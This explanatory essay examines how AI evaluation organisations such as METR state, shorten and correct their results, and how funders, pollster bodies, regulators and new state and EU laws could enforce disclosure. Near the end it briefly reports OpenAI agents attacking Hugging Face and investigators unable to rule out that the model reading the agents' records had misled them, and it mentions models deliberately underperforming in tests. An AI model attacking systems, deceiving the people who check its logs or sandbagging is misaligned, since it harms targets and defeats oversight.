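Most people who rely on an evaluation result never read the paper. They see a graph, a summary or a social media post, so a careful statement of the paper's limitations helps them only if the organisation's shorter statements agree with it. An outsider can check whether they agree without access to the data or the model.

### How to check for consistency

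1. Collect everything the organisation has published about the claim: the abstract and body of the paper, the blog summary, the graph, social media posts, interviews, testimony and later notes. Save a dated copy of each, because web pages change.
2. Choose the most careful version as the reference. It is usually in the paper's results or limitations section.
3. Put the exact words of each statement in its own row of a table. A paraphrase can hide the change that matters.
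4. Mark any difference in scope (which tasks, at what success rate), certainty (intervals, conditions, words such as "may"), population (which people, which AI models) and date (which version of the data).
5. For each difference, write down what someone who saw only that statement would wrongly expect.
6. Send the table to the organisation and ask about the differences before publishing it.

The fifth step is to separate harmless shortening from distortion. Leaving out the name of a statistical method is harmless, but leaving out the word "software" may lead an employer to expect the same results from an AI accountant. Figures can differ without being inconsistent if the organisation has new data and dates both of them.

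### METR's time-horizon claim, statement by statement

The table condenses METR's main statements of the claim, from the paper by Kwa and colleagues to the notes that followed it.

| Statement | Scope | Certainty | People timed | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's abstract, March 2025 | Tasks that AI models complete half the time; forecast for software only | "Approximately" seven months; forecast holds only if the results generalise to real software work | "Humans", with expertise in the field | Models from 2019 to early 2025 |
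| Body of the paper | Lists ways the tasks differ from real work | Intervals for horizons and trend | Skilled professionals with little context | The same |
| Blog summary, March 2025 | Tasks that "AI agents can complete"; no success rate; software only in the forecast | "Consistently" exponential; forecast has no condition | "Humans" | "Past 6 years" |
| Launch thread on X, opening post, March 2025 | Tasks that AIs can do; neither software nor a success rate | "A kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'" | None mentioned | None given |
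| Limitations note, January 2026 | Mostly software and research tasks | Wide intervals, with a warning about precision | Skilled professionals, slower than top engineers | Models up to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Live graph, February 2026 onwards | Software tasks, at 50% or 80% success | "Predicted" success; since May, a warning about results above 16 hours | "Human expert"; new hire or freelancer in the FAQ | Dated update log |
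| Note on modelling, March 2026 | The 228 tasks in version 1.1 | Results under many alternative methods | Timed people, or researchers' estimates | Corrected data up to Claude Opus 4.6 |

Most of the detail was lost on launch day. The paper lists five differences between its tasks and real ones, which Nathan Witkin quotes in Transformer. In the paper's tasks, a computer can mark all the work, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the surroundings stay largely the same unless the AI changes them. The blog's three-sentence summary understandably leaves these differences out, but it also omits the success rate and the condition on the forecast, which would have taken only a few words.

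The forecast in METR's blog summary reads "in under five years", but Witkin quotes it as "in under a decade". If METR edited the sentence, a dated note beside it would show readers which forecast is current.

The description of the people who were timed changes less noticeably. METR defines a time horizon at the top of its live graph page by how long a "human expert" takes, but warns only further down that its times are probably too long for an expert. Someone who reads only the definition will think the AI models are closer to experts than METR's evidence shows.

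In September 2026 the same FAQ still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the estimate from August 2025. In January, METR (2026) had announced version 1.1 of its task suite, with a new estimate for GPT-5 of 214 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes). Even if the March correction cut that by the full 20%, it would be about 2 hours 50 minutes. Both estimates were correct for their version of the suite, but the FAQ does not state which version it uses.

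A smaller mismatch probably has an innocent explanation. METR describes six runs per task on its live page but gives eight as the usual number in its March note. METR may have changed its practice, so a checker should ask before calling the mismatch an error.

### Did the headline wording mislead?

In Transformer, Witkin calls a post from METR's launch thread "an uncontroversial example of misleading science communication" and the blog summary "barely an improvement". In his view, METR measured only whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks, not the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. He also objects to the word "humans" because of the particular people METR timed. He does credit the researchers with being open about how unrealistic the tasks were.

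METR did not comment before the article appeared, but most of an answer can be found in its other publications and in readers' replies to Witkin. The limits were in the paper from the start, and even the short blog summary restricts its forecast to software. The broad wording was also less wrong than it might have been, because METR's July 2025 follow-up study found similar exponential trends in other fields. One reader argued that this probably refutes critics who had expected the trend to stop at software. Another thought that people share the graph because it shows steady growth, which does not depend on exactly how long the humans took.

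This is a good defence of the trend but a weaker one of the wording. METR did not have the July results in March, so it had no basis then for a claim about AI tasks in general. "The length of tasks AIs can do" also describes a level as well as a trend, and the levels differ enormously between fields. Witkin is right that the launch wording was too broad, but he goes too far in concluding that the benchmark cannot support any meaningful claim. Nothing in the record suggests that METR meant to deceive anyone.

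METR's clarifications were clear but slow:

- The study of other fields came four months after the paper.
- The METR note on limitations came after ten months.
- The live page, with its FAQ, went up after nearly eleven. There METR answers "No" to the question of whether an 8-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs. One of its reasons is that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work instead of leaving the marking to a computer.

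By the time the limitations note appeared, the US Council of Economic Advisers was citing the original blog post.

### How METR announced the March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed the regularisation mistake in its code and added one line to the log on its live page: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry included the date and the cause, but not which models the mistake affected, in which direction or by how much.

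The full explanation came 17 days later and was unusually thorough. In the METR note, Alexander Barry gave the 20% figure, published the faulty formula and charted the old and new values for every model. He also wrote that one clear mistake raises the suspicion that there are others, and he looked for them. But METR must have had the new values when it updated the graph, so it could have logged the size and direction of the change that day.

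Older statements are harder to correct. The January announcement of version 1.1 gave time horizons from the faulty code, and a forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, had already used it to argue that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Anyone checking whether METR added a correction to the January page needs a copy saved after 3 March.

For the original paper, a note on the data page is probably enough, because the mistake barely changed the long-run trend, which was the paper's main claim. An organisation should correct a page prominently when the error changes something that readers of that page would rely on.

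### When the abstract outruns the experiment

A paper's abstract can also claim more than its methods section supports. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in *Frontier Lag*, the 2026 audit behind the VERSIO-AI checklist. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code.

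The same model classified each abstract's conclusion as being about the models tested or about AI in general. The researchers corrected for the model's mistakes using a sample of 231 papers coded by people. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

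In their hypothetical example, a paper tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Every step is understandable, but a doctor who reads the headline learns nothing about the stronger models on sale that day.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. The tested models were behind by a median of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

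The size of that gap is much less certain than its direction. Most papers did not give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians between 3.8 and 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median was 3.5 points.

Undisclosed settings make the problem worse. For models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on, as did 21.2% of papers whose full text was available. In fields where the researchers expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers had all three of these faults: a model well behind the best, weak or undocumented settings, and a general claim with no human comparison. A looser definition raises that to 36.8%.

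The audit compared the gap in papers reporting that AI fails with the gap in papers with positive findings, and found no clear difference. This goes against the common suspicion that papers reporting failure mostly tested outdated models, because their gap should then have been larger.

The audit has weaknesses, most of which its authors disclose:

- They used a different language model from the one in their registered plan, mainly because it was cheaper and let them cover more papers.
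- They continued when one measure of agreement came out at 0.79, although the plan required them to stop below 0.80.
- A language model settled disagreements between the two human coders, who were the authors themselves, under the direction of one of them. Using one coder's labels alone would put the share of general claims at 50.2% or 58.6%.

The 52.5% is also not the share of misleading abstracts, because a general conclusion from a dozen leading models counts the same as one from a single old model. The audit did not test whether better models would have reversed any paper's findings.

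The same check can be applied to the audit itself. Its title contains the word "Misrepresentation", and a footnote explains that this does not imply bad faith, but anyone who sees only the title will miss the footnote. The abstract gives both the 10.45-point and 3.5-point gaps, which is good practice, but the conclusion repeats only the larger one.

### What health research adds

Researchers in health communication have studied the next step, from paper to press release to news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

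| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' own press releases. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. But the study was observational, and press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. The researchers also treated the journal article as the standard, so they could not count exaggeration that began there.

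In *Claims of causality in health news*, published in BMC Medicine, Adams and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to four groups. In one group, they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence. In another, they added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and the control group got neither. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

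The effects were small when Adams and colleagues compared the groups as assigned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had tried to align the release with the evidence, and in 52% when they had not. Press offices did not always adopt the changes, and many releases in the other groups were already cautious. When the researchers compared releases by what they contained, the figures were 60% and 32%, but this comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence of cause. Whether or not the researchers had tried to align the claims, 55% of releases made the news.

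When press releases were compared by their actual content, about 20% of news stories included a caveat if the release had one, and almost none did if it had none. It is therefore safer to put a limit inside the main claim (such as "software tasks") than in a separate sentence that journalists can cut.

Some of this may not carry over to AI. The health studies mostly examined claims of cause and effect, which a writer can soften by replacing "causes" with "may be linked to". METR's launch post left out the word "software", and adding "may" would not have fixed that. Evaluation organisations also reach readers directly through posts and screenshots, and neither study measured how often people share a cautious post. A press release is usually news for a week, while people have kept sharing METR's graph for more than a year, with new models added to it.

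### Working rules for an organisation

These rules would have prevented most of the problems in METR's record, and none of them needs a large press office.

1. Agree one wording for each claim before publication, with the essential limits inside it. For a time horizon, these are the kind of task, the success rate and the kind of people timed. Staff can shorten anything else.
2. Show the interval on the graph. Put the kind of task, success rate, version and date inside the image, because screenshots lose the caption. If an interval runs off the top of the chart, print its upper limit.
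3. Keep one dated change log for each claim. Every entry should give the reason for the change, the results affected, the direction and size of the effect, and a link to the old values.
4. Name the person who signs off each public statement. It should be someone who knows the analysis, did not write the post and has the authority to stop it.
5. Send corrections through every channel that carried the claim, and to organisations that republish the data. Add a dated note to old pages and leave the original wording visible.

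Under the third rule, METR's log entry for 3 March could have read:

> We fixed a mistake in our curve-fitting code. The 50% time horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, and those of earlier models change less. Most 80% time horizons rise. The old and new values for every model are at [link]. Our January announcement of version 1.1 uses the old values.

The first rule matters most on social media. Suppose a member of staff drafts this post about METR's December 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5:

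> Claude Opus 4.5 can now work on its own for almost five hours! AI is getting twice as good every seven months.

The draft mistakes the difficulty of the tasks for the time the AI works alone. It leaves out software, the success rate and the interval, and it turns a doubling of task length into "twice as good". A better version would be:

> We estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled newcomers 4h 49m (95% CI: 1h 49m to 20h 25m). That measures task difficulty, not how long it can work alone, and our tasks are tidier than real work. Data: [link]

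This fits within the 280 characters of a standard post on X, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the limits. It omits the trend because that needs its own interval and would be better in a second post.

If sign-off would delay an urgent correction, the organisation can publish the correction in two stages, as METR did, provided the first notice gives the direction and approximate size of the change.

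### Responsibility for other people's misuse

METR's graph now reaches far beyond specialists. In Transformer, Witkin cites the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark. Witkin adds that people often post screenshots of the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR never claimed that, and it cannot track every screenshot.

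An organisation is fully responsible for its own words, and partly responsible for misreadings its wording invites. Epoch AI is mistaken when it describes a model's time horizon as the "longest task that the model can complete", but the phrase is close to METR's own summary, "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". The Council of Economic Advisers could have added "software" to its sentence, but it would not have needed to if METR's sentence had included the word.

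An evaluation organisation is much less responsible for a claim when someone else has added their own argument to its results. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* takes the recent pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away. The post names METR's benchmark as its source and says growth will probably slow, so readers can tell the measurement from the speculation. METR does not have to answer for the three-year forecast, even if it turns out to be badly wrong.

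An organisation gains attention, and possibly funding, when people exaggerate its results, so it should not stay silent about a misreading it knows is widespread. A sensible minimum is to publicly correct any error in a government report, a major newspaper or a partner's database, and to ask the publisher to fix it. For errors elsewhere, a clear FAQ and a graph with its limits printed on it are about as much as anyone can reasonably expect.

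## Who can enforce disclosure

An evaluation organisation can adopt good rules for its limitations statements and announcements, and then ignore them. Whether anyone outside can hold it to those rules depends on which statements the enforcer covers, who detects a breach, who decides whether there was one, and what the sanction is. A weakness in one of these can make strengths in the others useless. For instance, a heavy penalty for errors in a paper does nothing about a misleading post on social media.

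| Enforcer | Statements covered | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Whatever the grant agreement lists | Grant staff, or outsiders who complain | The funder | Withheld payment, no renewal |
| Journal or conference | The paper and its data | Reviewers, data editors, people who try to repeat the work | Editors or programme chairs | Rejection, correction, retraction |
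| Contract with a developer | Whatever the two sides agreed | The two sides | The two sides, then a court | Damages, loss of access |
| Membership body | Members' published results | Anyone who complains | Usually a committee of peers | Public censure, expulsion |
| Accreditation body | The accredited work | Inspectors | The accreditor | Loss of accreditation |
| Regulator or court | Whatever the law names | Officials, rivals, complainants | Officials or judges | Fines, orders, public correction |

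### Funders, journals and contracts

Funders set the conditions of their grants, so a grant agreement can cover blog posts and graphs as well as papers. From 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required the researchers it funded to put their papers in a public archive, but many did not comply. In 2013 it began to withhold the next instalment of a grant if papers were missing, and monthly submissions roughly doubled. Withholding money worked because staff could check a database for missing papers and the researchers needed the money soon.

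Funders of AI evaluations should ask for things anyone can look up: the results for each task, a dated change log, a list of sponsors, and a correction on every page that carried an error. A condition such as "report limitations fairly" would be much harder to enforce. Funders should also take complaints from outsiders, because they may not look hard for faults in a grantee's most popular chart themselves.

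Journals and conferences have a stronger sanction but cover much less. *Science* published a study in 2014 of whether canvassers could change voters' views on same-sex marriage, and retracted it less than six months later. Its reasons included false statements about who had sponsored the study and how participants had been paid. Peer review had missed the fraud, which came to light only because two graduate students tried to extend the study. They could not match its response rates and contacted the survey company, which knew nothing about the project.

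An editor can enforce disclosure in a paper but has no power over METR's blog post about its time-horizon result, or over the live graph. The Council of Economic Advisers took the result from the blog post.

Contracts between evaluators and developers can work against disclosure. The FrontierMath contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI as its sponsor, and Epoch complied. A better contract would require both sides to publish its main terms and would forbid the developer from ending access over an unwelcome finding. Even then, readers usually cannot see the contract, and they could rarely sue over a breach because they are not parties to it.

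### How pollsters enforce disclosure

In opinion polling, as in AI evaluation, private organisations publish influential numbers that few readers can check. The British Polling Council, an association of polling companies, requires its members to publish the client, dates, sample size, question wording, weighting and full tables within two working days of a poll's release. Someone who finds details missing can ask the company for them and then complain to the Council.

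The Council does not judge whether a poll's method was good. This keeps complaints manageable, because a committee can decide whether a table is missing much faster than it can settle a statistical dispute.

These disclosure rules apply only once a result is public, so they do not cover polls that a company withholds. On the eve of the 2015 general election, a poll by the company Survation had the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, close to the final result. Other polls showed a near tie, and Survation did not publish its own. Its chief executive later said he had "chickened out".

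After the election, the Council and the Market Research Society set up an inquiry, which recommended that pollsters register voting polls before interviews begin. Evaluation organisations could do the same by logging the model, the task suite and the planned date before each evaluation. METR already warns readers that its list of models is incomplete. A register would also show readers which tests had started but never led to a published result. Entries for unreleased models could stay sealed until release.

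The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has a code of ethics for individual researchers and a voluntary transparency scheme for organisations. In 2009, after a member's complaint and an eight-month investigation, AAPOR found that Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University had broken the code by refusing to give basic details of a 2006 survey. The survey had estimated that the Iraq war had led to about 650,000 deaths. AAPOR took no position on whether the estimate was right.

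Burnham was not a member of AAPOR, so it could not expel him or make him release anything. It did warn readers that an important estimate lacked essential documentation, and it could defend that finding without redoing the survey. But the warning came more than two years after the estimate made headlines.

An equivalent body for AI evaluation would need a short list of items that evaluators must disclose, a public complaints procedure and deadlines for replies. Published reporting standards such as STREAM could supply the list. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers access and independence, but has no known penalty for evaluators that don't meet it. The field is so small that a committee of peers would often be judging colleagues or competitors. Statisticians and survey researchers from outside AI would be better judges of whether a report omits a margin of error or a list of excluded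 attempts.

### Public corrections of official statistics

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) oversees official statistics and comments publicly when politicians or departments misuse figures. It cannot fine anyone.

In a television debate in June 2024, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, claimed that Labour's plans would mean £2,000 more in tax for every working household. Two days later, the OSR pointed out that someone hearing the claim would not know that the figure was a total over four years. Journalists could use the correction immediately because it was specific and came from a body with no stake in the election, but the Conservatives continued to use the figure.

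Leaving out "over four years" is the same sort of omission as leaving out "software" and "50%" in statements about METR's results. A similar body for AI evaluation could publish a two-paragraph letter naming the missing condition. The letter would be more likely to influence an evaluation organisation than a party in an election campaign, because the organisation depends on its reputation for accuracy.

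Government evaluators may already be subject to complaints of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the OSR expects departments to disclose the sources of figures they use publicly. But the institute's test results are not official statistics, so it is unclear how far the OSR would pursue a complaint about them.

In the US, the Information Quality Act lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, which should include CAISI's reports, but the agency itself decides whether to make the correction. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the Salt Institute, an industry group that wanted the data behind government advice on salt, because the act gave it no legal right to the information or to a correction. An outsider who sued for CAISI's data under the act would probably fail for the same reason.

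### Accreditation and consumer protection

An accreditor can inspect unpublished files and procedures, which a complaints committee usually cannot. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* gathers the views of people who sell AI testing and auditing. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that people will always perceive bias when clients pay for their own assessments, so someone has to check the assessors. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work. Fathom has a stake in the outcome, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill on independent verification organisations.

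Losing official status hurts a financial auditor because companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must by law have an acceptable auditor. In 2024 the Commission accused the accounting firm BF Borgers of failing to follow auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 company filings. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing such companies. The sanction was effective, but it came after more than two years of faulty audits.

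Evaluation organisations can publish results without accreditation, so losing it would matter to them only if laboratories, governments or funders required it and agreed on the criteria. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that third parties can use to check whether AI systems and companies meet recognised standards. Shared specifications would make assessments easier to compare, but developers should not have the final say on which tests of their own products are acceptable.

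Regulators can use consumer protection law to act directly against a false claim. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The case involved a precise claim, a test that contradicted it and paying customers who might have relied on it. The Commission's powers mainly cover for-profit businesses, so they probably don't extend to most of what a non-profit such as METR publishes.

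### The law in October 2026

The main new laws and official schemes deal with audits that developers commission, or with what developers say. None directly regulates what an evaluation organisation publishes on its own account, though California's SB 813 comes closest.

#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to use qualified, independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. They must give any available reports by external evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the evaluators control publication.

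These duties fall on developers, as do the AI Act's fines for breaking its rules on such models, so an evaluator that exaggerates a result on its own website has not broken the Code.

The AI Office is still working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the requirements for evaluators, particularly those that developers engage. The call itself sets no requirements. It also excludes the AI Act's scientific panel and any experts the Commission appoints to carry out evaluations.

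That panel has some power to obtain evidence. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel has had 60 members since June. It can issue an alert that can lead to a Commission investigation, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Those documents could help the panel check a disputed evaluation, but TNW mentions no equivalent power to demand the evaluator's records.

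#### California

California enacted two related laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register first. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. METR's time-horizon research is not an audit of that kind, so the law does not affect it.

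AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to include a limitations statement describing anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public will see the auditor's registration details, except for trade secrets. These details include the standards the auditor applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate.

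The public will be able to report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. It also requires anyone who had significant responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit to wait 12 months before auditing it.

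The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply to the state for designation as an "independent verification organization". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider, among other things, material misrepresentations in audit reports or required disclosures, and conduct that reasonably calls an organisation's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question.

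That wording is broad enough to include a seriously misleading public claim, even one unrelated to an audit. It is unknown whether the agency will use it that way. The wording would apply only to organisations that had sought the designation, and the law does not require developers to hire one.

It is also unclear whether a research organisation could qualify as a verification organisation under SB 813. The bill defines a verification organisation as a kind of auditor, and an auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but under another clause such an organisation need not audit compliance with state law to register. If the agency reads the second clause generously, METR or Apollo Research could apply. They would then have to report each year on their methods and on any changes in funding that bear on their independence. They could redact sensitive details, but would have to describe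 each redaction and the reason for it.

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, the law requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The report must give the auditor's method, the kinds of information examined and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

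The developer makes the redactions, but it has to describe and justify them where it safely can. State officials are also entitled to a redacted copy, so the Attorney General may have to judge a developer's compliance from a document that the developer has redacted.

The Illinois law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers only developers, so METR could not break it by overstating its own findings, though a developer could by misrepresenting those findings to make a dangerous model look safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a misled reader cannot sue under it.

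#### The White House accord

In September 2026, the AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and a committee of the company's board receives the findings (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

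The quoted terms contain no duty to publish those findings and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. It also says the steps might become law. For now, each company can choose its own evaluator, and the accord does not cover the evaluator's other publications.

### Would stricter rules help?

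One reason for enforcement is fairness between evaluation organisations. METR released its data, and critics used them to find fault with its results. An organisation that released nothing would have avoided most of that criticism. If every organisation had to disclose the same basic facts, the more open ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. The FrontierMath case also suggests that good intentions are not enough, since Epoch AI revealed OpenAI's full role only after people complained.

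New rules would burden small non-profits most. AB 1405 limits some of that burden by capping registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and the auditor's description of its services at 500 words. But it also requires auditors to keep the evidence behind each audit for at least ten years. Fathom points to a larger problem, that nobody knows who is liable if an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. A large firm can insure itself or pay lawyers while the courts decide, but a non-profit with a dozen staff might stop doing evaluations.

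The California law also makes compliance easier for accountants. Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and their reports count as meeting its requirements if they follow those standards and cover the subjects the law specifies. Complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This is defensible because accountants already face strict rules and can lose their licences. But accounting standards are little help in deciding whether a model deliberately underperformed in a test. Large accounting firms may end up with most of the market, while the people who understand the models work for them as subcontractors or aren't involved.

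A large auditor is not necessarily independent either. Tech Policy Press cites Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud.

Developers could also use strict rules against their critics. Under AB 1405, anyone can file a misconduct report about a registered auditor, and the agency keeps it for ten years after the auditor leaves the register. A company unhappy with an audit could encourage complaints that take a small auditor months to answer. SB 813's broad wording about "integrity" creates a similar risk. In Illinois, a developer may restrict note-taking and copying on security grounds, which could leave an auditor with little evidence to defend a disputed finding.

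Developers who sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models under the Code's research access terms and follow conditions such as respecting users' data. According to Fathom, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence has called legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Such protection should also cover people who criticise evaluation organisations, since they may face similar pressure.

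Most of these dangers come from asking an enforcer to judge quality or character. Rules for public claims can avoid them by following the pollsters' approach of listing the facts that must appear, letting anyone complain that one is missing, requiring complainants to declare their interests, and publishing the complaint with the reply. A small organisation could answer such a complaint in an afternoon. In the US, this approach would be easier to defend as a voluntary scheme than as a law, because a law requiring non-profits to publish particular caveats would face a free-speech challenge.

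When a law requires an audit, it is reasonable to inspect the auditor and threaten removal, because people will rely on the audit to judge whether a company is complying, and the auditor has a paying client.

The official guidance for evaluators is no substitute for either approach. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces an international best-practice document that offers recommendations, and the announcement mentions no penalty for ignoring them. It also links to French advice that evaluators with limited resources should first identify the decision their work will inform, then start with light tests. Disclosure rules could likewise require the most from claims that could affect a model's release or a government's policy.

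### Who pays for independent checks

A rule that invites outsiders to find errors will achieve little if no outsider can afford the search. According to TNW, METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

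Funding from another source would have solved only part of this problem. The investigators would also have needed a different developer's model, or many more human readers, to check a random sample of what GPT-5.6 Sol had read. OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its internal logs to a competitor, but running an openly available model on OpenAI's own computers could be a workable compromise.

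A 2025 Tech Policy Press article proposes a pooled fund, under which an independent non-profit would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the article estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

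The proposal does not explain who would impose those sanctions, or what would stop a company from leaving the fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy would deal with the second problem. Neither a voluntary fund nor a levy guarantees access to the models, so a company could pay its share and still give the assessors only a week with its next release.

The proposal covers first assessments, but a fund could also set aside money for repeating important ones. Other fields already pay for such checks. The Dutch Research Council launched a €3 million programme for replication studies in 2016. The University of Bern's ERROR project pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential papers, with bonuses for finding serious ones, and pays the papers' authors for taking part. Paying the authors makes sense for AI evaluations too, because answering a checker's questions and preparing private tasks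 take staff time that a small organisation may not have.

A useful first project would be to time new people on the 26 longest tasks in METR's suite that have only estimated human times. Suppose the fund wants four successful attempts at each task, half of all attempts fail, and the average attempt takes 16 hours at $100 an hour. The wages would be:

26 tasks × 8 attempts × 16 hours × $100 ≈ $333,000

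Recruitment, bonuses and supervision would add to that cost, and some tasks may take much longer than 16 hours. Even so, the wages cost less than the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation, and are about 3.3% of the smallest annual contribution that Tech Policy Press suggests.

The fund should choose which claims to retest based on how influential they are, and someone other than the organisation that made the claim should choose the checker. The fund should pay the checker the same amount whether or not the result holds up, and publish the outcome either way. Otherwise checkers would have a reason to look for a dramatic failure, and readers would never hear about the results that held up.
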